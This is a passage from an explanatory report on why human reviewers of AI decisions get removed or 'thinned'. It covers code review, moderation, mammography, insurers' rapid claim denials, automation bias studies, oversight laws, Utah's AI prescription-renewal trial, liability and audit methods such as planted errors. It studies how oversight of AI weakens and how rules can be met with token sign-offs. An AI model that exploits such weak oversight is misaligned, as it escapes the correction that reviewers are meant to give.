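| Cost share | Perhaps 3–7%, on assumed pay and review time | None found; TikTok's whole safety budget was $2 billion | None found; perhaps $2.50 a woman | None found; perhaps $20 a ride |
| Ease of replacement | High for low-risk changes | High for repetitive cases, lower for appeals | High if the first reader has AI support | High, if the car can ask for remote help |
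| Response of demand to price | No estimate found; changes tripled at one company | No estimate found | No estimate found; guidelines set who is eligible | No estimate found |
| Who bears the loss from an error | The company and its customers | Mostly users; the platform if regulators fine it | Mostly the woman | Passengers and other road users; the operator if it is liable |
| Protection | Company policy and audit standards, which can allow automated approval | No rule found that requires a person | Guidelines and program rules | No federal standards for the remote staff who remain |
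| What happened | Removal for 19% of changes at Intercom and 58% in one Vercel repository; thinning at the company with 802 developers | Removal for most deletions at TikTok; hundreds of jobs cut since 2024 | Removal for about 88% of women in one arm of a trial | Removal at Waymo; still present at some companies |

Safety drivers have by far the largest cost share. The other three shares are probably all small, and their order is close to guesswork, but code reviewers may come second, moderators third and second readers last. Safety drivers also rank first by degree of removal, followed by moderators, code reviewers and second readers.

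The cost-share order and the removal order have the same first and last roles but swap the middle two. This is weak support for cost share as a predictor, because a random ranking of the four roles would match the removal order at least this well one time in six (4 of 24 possible orders). The cost-share order also depends on assumed wages, and some totals are missing.

Moderators have probably lost more of their decisions to AI than code reviewers have, because platforms handle far more cases, many of them repetitive, and users bear most of the harm from mistakes. A software company, by contrast, has to fix its own faulty code. Second readers of mammograms have kept their role, although the evidence for replacing them is the strongest of the four cases and the only evidence that includes a large randomized trial. Screening programs would have to change their rules before they could act on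 it.

Waymo still employs remote assistants, who cost about a dollar a ride, because its cars sometimes can't handle a situation without help. If the cars needed help half as often, Waymo could probably manage with far fewer assistants per car, however little each one costs. The survival of these jobs is therefore weak support for the prediction that cheap roles are safe.

Cost explains differences within each role even less well. At Vercel, a person's approval costs about as much for a documentation fix as for a small change to the payment system, yet the company requires approval only for the payment change. Meta keeps people on account appeals while it automates repetitive reviews of graphic content, and MASAI kept the second reader for the examinations with the highest risk scores. In all three cases, the expected loss from an error predicted where people stayed better than the cost of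 the check did.

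## How reviewers stay in place but check less

A person can keep an oversight role and check very little. At the company with 802 developers, a staff list would have shown that more people were reviewing, but not that they were approving more changes without comment. Thinning can reduce a reviewer's time per case, attention, or authority to disagree with the machine, and the employer still complies with any rule that requires only a person's approval.

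### A reviewer's own reasons to stop checking

Thinning doesn't require an order from the employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and check nothing. The worker gains from a right result, loses from a wrong one, and dislikes effort. If the worker puts effort *s*, between 0 and 1, into checking, a common formula for the fraction of AI errors they catch is

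detection rate = 1 − exp(−αs)

Here α is the worker's skill at finding the AI's errors. With α = 1, half of the maximum effort catches 39% of errors and full effort catches 63%, so the second half of the effort finds less than the first. A worker who catches an error redoes the task, which takes effort and may also go wrong. It is worth starting to check at all only if

(1 − AI success rate) × [(benefit + loss) × human success rate − redo cost] × α > marginal cost of checking

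The first factor is how often there is an error to find, and the square brackets hold what finding one is worth to the worker. Huang and colleagues use a benefit of 8, a loss of 6 and a human success rate of 0.75. If redoing the task costs 2.5 and the marginal cost of checking is 1, finding an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The skill that makes checking worthwhile then depends on how good the AI is:

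| AI success rate | The worker checks if α exceeds | Errors such a worker would catch at full effort |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.36 | 30% |
| 80% | 0.63 | 46% |
| 90% | 1.25 | 71% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 92% |

Even a mediocre reviewer has a reason to check the AI's work when it is right 65% of the time, but only an excellent reviewer does once it is right 95% of the time.

Workers who do check also put in less effort as the AI improves. A worker with α = 2 could catch 86% of errors at full effort. By the same formulas, this worker chooses to catch 82% when the AI is 65% accurate, 69% when it is 80% accurate, and 38% when it is 90% accurate. Above about 94% accuracy, the worker stops checking. Until then, the worker misses about 6 errors per 100 decisions however good the AI is, because effort falls just fast enough to cancel the improvement. Final results still get better, since the worker has fewer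 tasks to redo and gets a quarter of those wrong. The exact balance depends on this detection formula and a constant marginal cost of checking, but any worker who weighs effort against results will tend to check a better AI less.

The employer may want much more checking than this. In Huang and colleagues' default example, the institution gains 14 from a right result, loses 12 from a wrong one, and bears only 30% of the worker's cost of effort. With a 95% reliable AI, it would want checks from anyone with α above 0.32, the level at which a worker could catch about 27% of errors. Workers don't start checking until α reaches 2.5. Those in between skip checks their employer wants, and the employer has trouble noticing because it sees only the results, which are nearly always right.

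Effort shrinks smoothly to zero as people move from checked to unchecked use of AI. The abrupt change happens when they stop doing the work themselves. For example, a worker with α = 0.25 would catch only 22% of errors at full effort. As long as the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, this worker does the task by hand and gets 75% right. Just above 57%, the effort saved outweighs the extra failures, and the worker accepts all the AI's output without looking at it. The success rate drops from 75% to 57%, and the value of the work to the institution falls from 6.75 to about 2.9. A claims reviewer who used to read each file and now receives a recommendation to sign could switch in the same way.

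The worker in this model knows exactly how reliable the AI is, so nobody is biased or mistaken. Overrating the AI makes things worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes how people who overestimate an AI system withdraw so much effort that a more capable system can lead to worse joint results. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had saved them time although it had made them 19% slower. The tools in that trial are now old, but programmers may still misjudge newer ones in the same way. Qi and Wang also cite a 2025 model by Bastani and Cachon in which it becomes harder to reward people for staying vigilant as AI gets more reliable. This is plausible, because careful and careless reviewers would both report hardly any errors.

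The evidence for the delegation model is thin. To show how its numbers could be estimated from data, Huang and colleagues use 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician, whose answer counted as right only if it matched the experts' on all 14 possible conditions. The clinician got 17 cases right working alone, and 15 in about a third less time when using the AI. The AI alone got 14. On the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. But the clinician using the AI got just one more case right than the AI alone, so the example illustrates the calculation and doesn't test the theory.

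### Doctors at health insurers

Many US states require a doctor at the insurer to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. This rule protects the doctor's job, but the best-known example of reviewers checking less comes from this work. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. According to those records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees told the reporters that the system, called PxDx, let doctors sign refusals without opening the patient's file. One doctor refused about 60,000 claims in one month, which would take 20 hours at the average speed.

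The 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a 1.2-second review costs 5 cents and a five-minute one costs $12.50. One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test, so a five-minute review would have cost less than 4% of the claim. This small share did not keep the review from being shortened. Across all 300,000 refusals, five-minute reviews would have cost about $3.7 million more, or over $22 million a year at the same rate.

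The insurer also has less incentive to check than the lender had, because catching a bad loan avoids a loss, while catching a wrongful refusal means paying the claim. The insurer pays for both the doctor's review and the treatment, and nearly all of the benefit goes to the patient unless the patient would otherwise have appealed, sued or changed insurers.

Cigna disputes this account. It called the reporting "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to one of those suits, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label makes little difference to thinning, since even simple software can prepare refusals faster than a doctor can read files.

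Performance targets can also reduce the time doctors have to check. Debby Day, who worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years, told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that managers warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk being fired. Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on their decisions. Day said she was finding errors in files that nurses had prepared, including wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases. In one file, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. People made these errors, but a reviewer under the same time pressure would have as little chance to catch an AI's. Huang and colleagues find the same effect when they add a time limit to their model. The limit can make thorough checking impossible and push workers toward accepting the AI's output.

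At UnitedHealth, another large insurer, the dispute is about how much authority staff have to depart from a tool's predictions. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and predicts how many days of rehabilitation the patient should need. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An employee with that target may study each case carefully and still have almost no room to disagree. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

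The suit against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these refusals, and that about 90% of those who did had them reversed. The 90% should not be read as the tool's error rate, as critics often do, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figures for all private Medicare plans have the same problem. In 2023 these plans refused 3.2 million requests, Potter reports. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so roughly 300,000 refusals were reversed and 2.8 million were never challenged. If one in ten of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, almost as many errors went uncorrected as were corrected on appeal.

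By late 2026, neither court had decided whether the insurers' reviewers did what the companies had promised:

- **Cigna.** The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let some of the case go ahead. The judge found that none of the six plaintiffs had made an adequate claim for the benefits themselves, but allowed them to amend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Other claims under federal benefits law and California's unfair competition law survived for three of the six. In August 2026 both sides asked for later deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).
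- **UnitedHealth.** In March 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota ordered the company to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that UnitedHealth's plan materials said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The case against the company depends on that promise, which lets the plaintiffs ask who really made the decisions. They couldn't have learned this from a list of the company's medical staff. The Cigna figures became public only because Cigna recorded its doctors' time and somebody showed the records to reporters.

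### What a human check adds

Checking less does harm only if the skipped checks would have caught something. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues ran the largest experiment on removing people from a checking task, published in June 2026 as *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the results of published social science papers and find errors in the papers' code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight.

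| | Results reproduced | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only teams | 94% | Most major errors |
| AI-assisted teams | 91% | Significantly fewer major errors than human-only teams |
| AI-led teams | 37% | Fewest, in every category |

The AI-led teams were also slower. These results are strong evidence that removing people would have been a mistake with the AI in the experiment, but Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound on what AI can do. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that newer agents, which run the analysis code on their own, can do the task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats CORE-Bench, a standard test of the same skill, as largely solved. The result for the assisted teams may last longer, because it concerns people. They kept full control and reproduced nearly as many papers, but they missed more of the major errors,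 as we would expect if they were less attentive.

Other experiments find that people make good AI output worse. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, most of them using one of 13 AI models. Experts graded the results from 0 to 7. On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5. The weaker models scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and people using them raised that to about 4.3. The strongest models scored about 5 to 6 alone, but people using them still averaged about 4.3.

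Participants could double their pay by earning a grade of 5 or more, so many could have gained from submitting the strongest models' work unchanged. Merali concludes that people lowered the quality of the output toward their own level. But these participants were doing the tasks, not reviewing finished work, and some may have written most of the answer themselves. A reviewer who can only approve or reject work might lower its quality less.

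*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) is closer to review, because participants saw a model's verdict on whether someone was lying and then gave their own. The better model was right 90% of the time alone, while people who saw its verdicts were right 76% of the time, even though they knew how accurate and how confident it was. With a weak model, people were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than the model alone. People are known to be bad at detecting lies, so a human check could add little on this task.

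These participants trusted the AI too little. Automation bias is the opposite mistake, accepting a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured it on 122 questions where a model had low confidence, the ones an employer would be most likely to send to a person. People who saw the model's two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the answers helped them when the model was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong.

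Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones both do harm, and which does more depends on how good the AI is. Suppose a reviewer accepts 77% of right answers and 61% of wrong ones, and that rejecting an answer always fixes a wrong one and spoils a right one. If the AI gets 90 answers in 100 right, the reviewer spoils about 21 and fixes about 4. If it gets 50 right, the reviewer spoils about 12 and fixes about 20. The reviewer does more good than harm only while the AI is right less than about 63% of the time. The real rates would differ from job to job, but a reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones much better than this makes the results worse once the AI is good.

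The wider research fits this arithmetic. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. By that standard, the combination did worse where the AI was better than people and did better where it wasn't. It also did worse on decisions and better on creative work, which is discouraging for oversight because reviewers mostly make decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks.

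Averages can hide cases where people add a lot. A review of 52 health care studies found that AI usually helped clinicians, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. A final sign-off is usually a handover, but MASAI avoided this by having the radiologist read the images, not just approve a verdict.

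People may also do better on selected cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that an AI was less accurate than human raters when its confidence was low, so sending raters only those cases could be more accurate than either working alone. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* found strong automation bias on such cases, which suggests that reviewers should form a view before they see the AI's answer. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, but it tested only 20 runs per condition and treats its findings on how people and AI combine as exploratory.

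These results complicate the objection to thinning. If a reviewer spoils more decisions than they fix, an employer that gives them less time may improve its results, at least on the errors it can measure. But the experiments all had known right answers, so they can't show what reviewers contribute when an AI system is wrong in a way nobody has thought to score. They also measured accuracy without weighing how much harm each error would do.

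### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who checks less also gets less practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this idea to AI agents, which ask for permission so often that many users stop reading the requests. The paper reports that experienced programmers who supervise coding agents assume that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

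In the delegation model, lost skill means a lower α. With a 90% reliable AI, a reviewer whose α slips from 1.3 to 1.2 falls below the threshold and stops checking, which removes the practice that might have restored the skill. A better AI also raises the threshold. The paper on AI agents describes a further loop, in which developers train new models on people's approvals, so careless approvals could teach the next model to repeat the errors. Both loops are arguments about what could happen, not measurements.

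Researchers have measured something narrower. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies linking sustained use of AI to weaker skills, less critical thinking and reduced vigilance. One found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These studies don't show that a loan officer misses more errors after five years of approving an AI's decisions. To show that, an employer would have to plant known errors among real cases and compare the same reviewers' detection rates over several years. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. That result measures checking directly, but it comes from a single exercise, so it reflects how people worked with AI that day and not a lasting loss of skill.

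Concern about the supply of future reviewers also rests mostly on theory. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, describes a "Missing Junior Loop", the loss of junior work that would give future checkers experience. It also describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts help build their own replacements by recording what they know as training data. Both ideas follow from assumptions about how people learn.

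If the theory is right, the damage would take years to appear. Suppose a lender has ten reviewers, one in ten leaves each year, and each replacement must first spend five years as a junior underwriter. If the lender stops hiring juniors today, those already in training can keep the number of reviewers at ten for five years. Five years after that, about six are left. The lender saves the juniors' pay immediately, and it may expect to hire reviewers trained by competitors, but that works only until the competitors stop hiring juniors too.

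Two things could prevent the shortage. The lender may need fewer reviewers by then, as Cabot Bank did when it reorganized its exceptions work. Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect AI to shorten training through simulated practice, which could give a junior thousands of loan files with known outcomes to judge. The trainee would see far more defaults than most underwriters do, and might become a better reviewer than people who learned on the job. This practice would help less with errors that AI systems have not made before, because no past files would contain them.

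## What keeps human reviewers in high-stakes decisions

Each measure for keeping people in high-stakes decisions mainly affects one factor in whether a reviewer is worth employing. Laws that require a person rule out substitutes, liability raises the employer's share of the loss from an error, staffing rules are meant to help reviewers catch more errors, and reviewing only a sample of decisions or using public money lowers what the employer pays for review.

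### Laws that require a person

Some laws require a person to make each decision, while others only require that a person can step in.

| Law | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them; deployers assign competent people to do it | December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
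| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | No decision with legal or similarly serious effects based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, laws and explicit consent | May 25, 2018 |
| California's SB 1120 | Only a qualified, licensed clinician may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | January 1, 2025 |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | An insurer's medical director reviews each such refusal and uses independent judgment | July 1, 2026 |

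The AI Act requires human overseers to be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). It requires people to confirm individual results only in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. That rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if a law treats it as disproportionate. A lender could probably replace its approvers with someone who monitors the system and can stop it, and still comply with the Act.

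An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for credit assessment, employment and other stand-alone uses, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same new date. Under the transitional rules described in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers most systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly. A private lender could therefore put off its duties by installing a system before that date.

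*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But its third paragraph preserves deployers' freedom to organize their own resources, so they can choose how many reviewers to employ and how long reviewers spend on each case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that nobody has yet clearly defined "effective" oversight, so regulators will find compliance hard to test. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies point to an organizational chart and assume that it is enough.

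Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person who changes nothing. Regulators' guidance tries to prevent this by counting human involvement only when the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. But Article 22 has wide exceptions. When an automated decision is necessary for a contract, the company may let software decide as long as it offers human intervention to those who ask, so applicants who never ask may get no human review. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making this exception easier to use.

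The two state laws are the strictest of the four, and they apply to refusals, which insurers otherwise have little incentive to check. Insurers can still automate approvals, and neither law sets a minimum review time per case. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to self-funded employer health plans, which cover most Americans with insurance through work.

Such laws can stop an employer from removing the reviewer because an inspector can verify that a person signed. How carefully that person checked is much harder to verify, so the employer decides how much checking to pay for. Suppose the lender's $2 check takes three minutes and catches 30% of errors, and each further minute catches the same fraction of the remaining errors. If 1% of decisions contain errors and each error costs the lender $500, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. A lender that must have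 a signature then does best to pay for the signature and no checking. If each error instead costs $5,000, the legal duty is the same, but the lender does best to pay for about 18 minutes per case, which would catch 89% of errors.

Crew agreements and laws kept firemen on diesel locomotives for decades, but the rule that a doctor must review refusals of insurance claims on medical grounds did not prevent the 1.2-second reviews in Cigna's records.

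### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Governments can also loosen such rules. A 2024 Utah law lets a state office temporarily waive specific regulations so that companies can test AI. The best-known waiver went to Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system can't start patients on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

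The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months. They move doctors through three of the oversight roles described at the start:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors do | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Review every AI decision before the pharmacy receives a renewal | Approver of each decision |
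| Two | Next 1,000 | Review every AI decision afterwards | Auditor of all decisions |
| Three | All later ones | Review 5–10% of renewals each month | Auditor of samples |

In phase three, at least nine in ten renewals would take effect without a doctor ever checking them, except for cases that the system, a patient or a pharmacist refers to a doctor. A doctor's name can still stay on the prescription, because the state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a provider who relies on the AI and is involved in a renewal only as its "named prescriber".

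The state medical board was not consulted before the launch. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgment, because patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal, and that Doctronic had to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

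Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the disagreements, after which at least one of the two doctors had accepted 97% of the recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, that would mean 720 recommendations to renew, about 65 initial disagreements and about 22 recommendations that neither doctor accepted. The AI would decline to renew the other 280, and doctors would consider it too cautious in about 87 of those cases.

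These figures suggest that the system rarely makes a glaring mistake, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that clinicians agreed with it as often as with each other. But the doctors who judged the renewals worked for Doctronic and used information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss something it had failed to ask about. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use without prior review.

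A second agreement, with Legion Health, sets pass marks for psychiatric drug renewals. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would have fallen short of the first mark, as would its 97% after a second opinion, though only narrowly. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about rare harm. If one renewal in 2,000 caused a serious injury, the 1,250 test cases would more likely than not include none, but 100,000 renewals would include about 50.

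About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Seven months in, Doctronic was still in phase one, so its results show how the AI performs with an approver, and only indirectly what would happen without one.

The loosening is still spreading. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it won't intervene. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the experiment included four companies and two large health systems had signed on. Legal protection for human reviewers can evidently weaken before anyone has measured what they add.

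### Making the deployer pay for errors

Liability can give an employer a reason to want human reviewers to check decisions as well as sign them. In the earlier example, the $2 human check lost the lender 50 cents per decision because the lender bore only $500 of a $5,000 error. If a court made the lender pay the full $5,000, the same check would gain it $13 per decision.

The lender may not have to pay the full amount for the person to be worth keeping. At the error and detection rates used earlier, how much is enough depends on what else is checking the decisions:

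| Other checks in place | Loss per error at which the person is worth $2 | Fraction of other people's $4,500 the lender must pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $667 | 4% |
| An AI checker whose detections are independent of the person's | $889 | 9% |
| An AI checker that catches nearly the same errors | $4,000 | 78% |

Fairly weak liability can therefore preserve human review. But only nearly complete liability will preserve a reviewer who mostly repeats what software finds, and the employer may be right to dismiss such a reviewer.

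Weak liability may still fall short of the 4%, because people must first notice an error, trace it to the deployer and pursue a claim. If only 0.2% of those harmed pursued one, matching the alleged appeal rate in the UnitedHealth case, the lender would expect to pay $509 per error and would still drop the check. At 12%, the appeal rate for private Medicare plans, it would pay up to $1,040 and keep a person whose detections are independent. A deployer can lower the share of harmed people who claim by making its decisions hard to understand or its complaint process slow.

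Insolvency is another limit. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets runs a system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10,000. A reviewer paid $80,000 a year who halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $250,000 a year but the company's expected loss by only $5,000. Compulsory insurance could close this gap if the insurer could pay the full claim and charged a lower premium for effective review. If the insurer checked only whether the company had a reviewer, the company could get the discount while making the review less thorough.

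Insurers also need data to set a price. If a system causes a disaster once in a million decisions, three million decisions without a disaster would not rule out that rate. An insurer would need data on nearly 50 million decisions with a reviewer, and as many without, to show with reasonable confidence that reviewers halve the rate, so premiums for losses this rare would depend mostly on judgment.

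Utah waived licensing enforcement but left patients' legal remedies intact, though it is less clear what those remedies are. The health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems with it, but that the courts haven't decided whether a company behind an AI has the same responsibility. According to TechTarget, she also wrote that the contract is murky about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The state has since required the company to clarify liability in its terms. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind. Whether the policy makes Doctronic more careful depends on how the premium changes with what the company's doctors find.

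*Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends liability rules that make firms bear the risk of rare, very large losses, and predicts a market for companies that verify and insure AI output. These changes would reward good checking, whether by people or software. But the argument is theoretical, and there is little direct evidence yet on how liability changes the review of AI decisions.

Making the reviewer liable works less well. In the delegation model by Huang and colleagues, suppose a reviewer's skill at finding errors, α, is 1.3. With the costs used earlier, checking a 95% reliable AI becomes worthwhile for this reviewer only if their own loss from a failure rises from 6 to about 16. For a 99% reliable AI, the loss would have to reach about 98. Few people would accept a job with such penalties, and Huang and colleagues find that changing workers' incentives can either improve or worsen the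 institution's results.

### Rules about how reviewers work

Staffing rules are meant to raise the detection rate directly, and the simplest is a minimum time per case. One minute for each of Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 5,000 hours, the work of about 15 full-time doctors over the two months. But software can record only how long a file was open, and a reviewer can leave it open while doing something else.

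A caseload limit is easier to enforce, because an outsider needs to know only the number of decisions and the number of reviewers. At five minutes a case, a doctor can review about 2,000 claims in a month of full-time work. The doctor at Cigna who refused about 60,000 claims in a month would have stood out. An employer could evade the limit by grouping many decisions into one "case" or by counting staff who mostly do other work.

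An employer can test whether reviewers find errors, which time limits can't show, by planting known errors among real cases. Airports do this with X-ray screeners. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. If a loan reviewer finds 30 of 100 planted errors, the true detection rate for such errors is probably between 22% and 40%. If 0.1% of real cases contain errors, learning as much from them would take about 100,000 decisions, and someone would have to know which ones were wrong.

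Planted errors may also give reviewers a reason to keep looking. In the delegation model with a 95% reliable AI, planting enough errors to raise the share of wrong files from 5% to 10% halves the skill a reviewer needs for checking to be worthwhile, as long as catching a planted error is worth as much to the reviewer as catching a real one. Only about one file in 19 has to be planted. The method fails if reviewers can easily recognize the planted errors, and it doesn't test whether they catch kinds of error that nobody has thought to plant.

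Reviewers must also be free to act on what they find. Article 14 requires this, but a target like the one alleged at UnitedHealth would make the power to overrule worthless. A regulator could check for this by requesting each reviewer's overrides, results on planted errors and performance ratings. If the reviewers who caught the most planted errors had the worst ratings, the employer would be penalizing good review.

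*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes training people to recognize their own fatigue, rotating them between tasks, preserving time for the underlying work, and designing interfaces that slow them down at important points. These measures follow from decades of research on automation. The paper argues for trying them with AI agents but does not test how many more errors people would catch.

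### Cheaper review

An employer that can't afford to check every decision carefully can still choose which ones to check. Suppose the lender makes 10,000 decisions containing 100 errors, and 60 of those errors are in the tenth of cases with the highest risk scores. Under the detection rates assumed above, a reviewer who spends fifteen minutes on each file catches 83% of the errors in the files they review.

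| Plan | Cost | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes on every case | $20,000 | 30 |
| Fifteen minutes on the riskiest tenth | $10,000 | 50 |
| Fifteen minutes on a random tenth | $10,000 | 8 |

The risk-based plan catches more errors for half the money, but it depends on the risk score. The deployer usually designs the score and may count only risks to itself. A lender, for example, could rate wrongly approved loans as dangerous and wrongly refused ones as harmless. Even a score designed in good faith misses cases. Vercel's missed some security changes, and MASAI's missed many cancers that appeared between screenings.

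A random sample catches few errors, but it can reveal those the score misses, so an employer needs to review some cases chosen at random and some chosen by score. Random sampling may reveal rare errors slowly. Suppose Doctronic's system handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one serious error in each thousand. Doctors sampling 5–10% would see one on average every 10 to 20 months, even if they recognized every error they saw. Random sampling can help an auditor detect a common problem and have it fixed, but it cannot protect the individual patient.

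Better evidence makes review cheaper by helping reviewers find more errors in the same time. The lender could show its reviewers the original payslip next to the income that the AI extracted, or ask them to record a view before they see the AI's decision. Unlike a rule, better evidence is something an employer with weak incentives may want anyway. The employer could also use the gain to cut reviewers' hours without raising the detection rate.

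### Reviewers whom the deployer doesn't pay

Public money can make up the difference between what a check is worth to the deployer and what it is worth to everyone. The lender's check costs $2 and is worth $1.50 to the lender and $15 in total. If the government paid a quarter of the cost, as in the food-assistance simulation described earlier, the lender would break even.

If the lender also had an AI checker whose detections were independent of the human reviewer's, the reviewer would add only about $1.13 of value per decision for the lender, but $11.25 in total. A subsidy of about 88 cents per decision would be enough for the lender to keep the reviewer, whose total value exceeds the full cost of the check by $9.25. A subsidy for reviewers who repeat the AI's work would mostly be wasted, so the government would have to know what reviewers find that the AI misses.

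A subsidy alone leaves the deployer in charge of the reviewer's targets and career. A reviewer of AI decisions who worked for a separate employer would have less reason to approve quickly or to protect the company. US slaughterhouses already work this way, with government inspectors examining the carcasses and taxpayers funding their regular hours. The state's decision to commission an outside evaluation of Doctronic reflects the same concern for independence.

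Independent review also has weaknesses. The deployer still controls what information reaches the reviewer and may do less checking of its own once somebody else is responsible. The government may understaff the service to save money, and reviewers who aren't affected by delays may take too long. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests funding verification tools and records of correct answers as public goods. For example, a shared set of loan files with known outcomes would help every lender and regulator test both people and software. Such a resource might do more good than paying reviewers, but it would not secure any particular reviewer's job.

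### The case against requiring a reviewer

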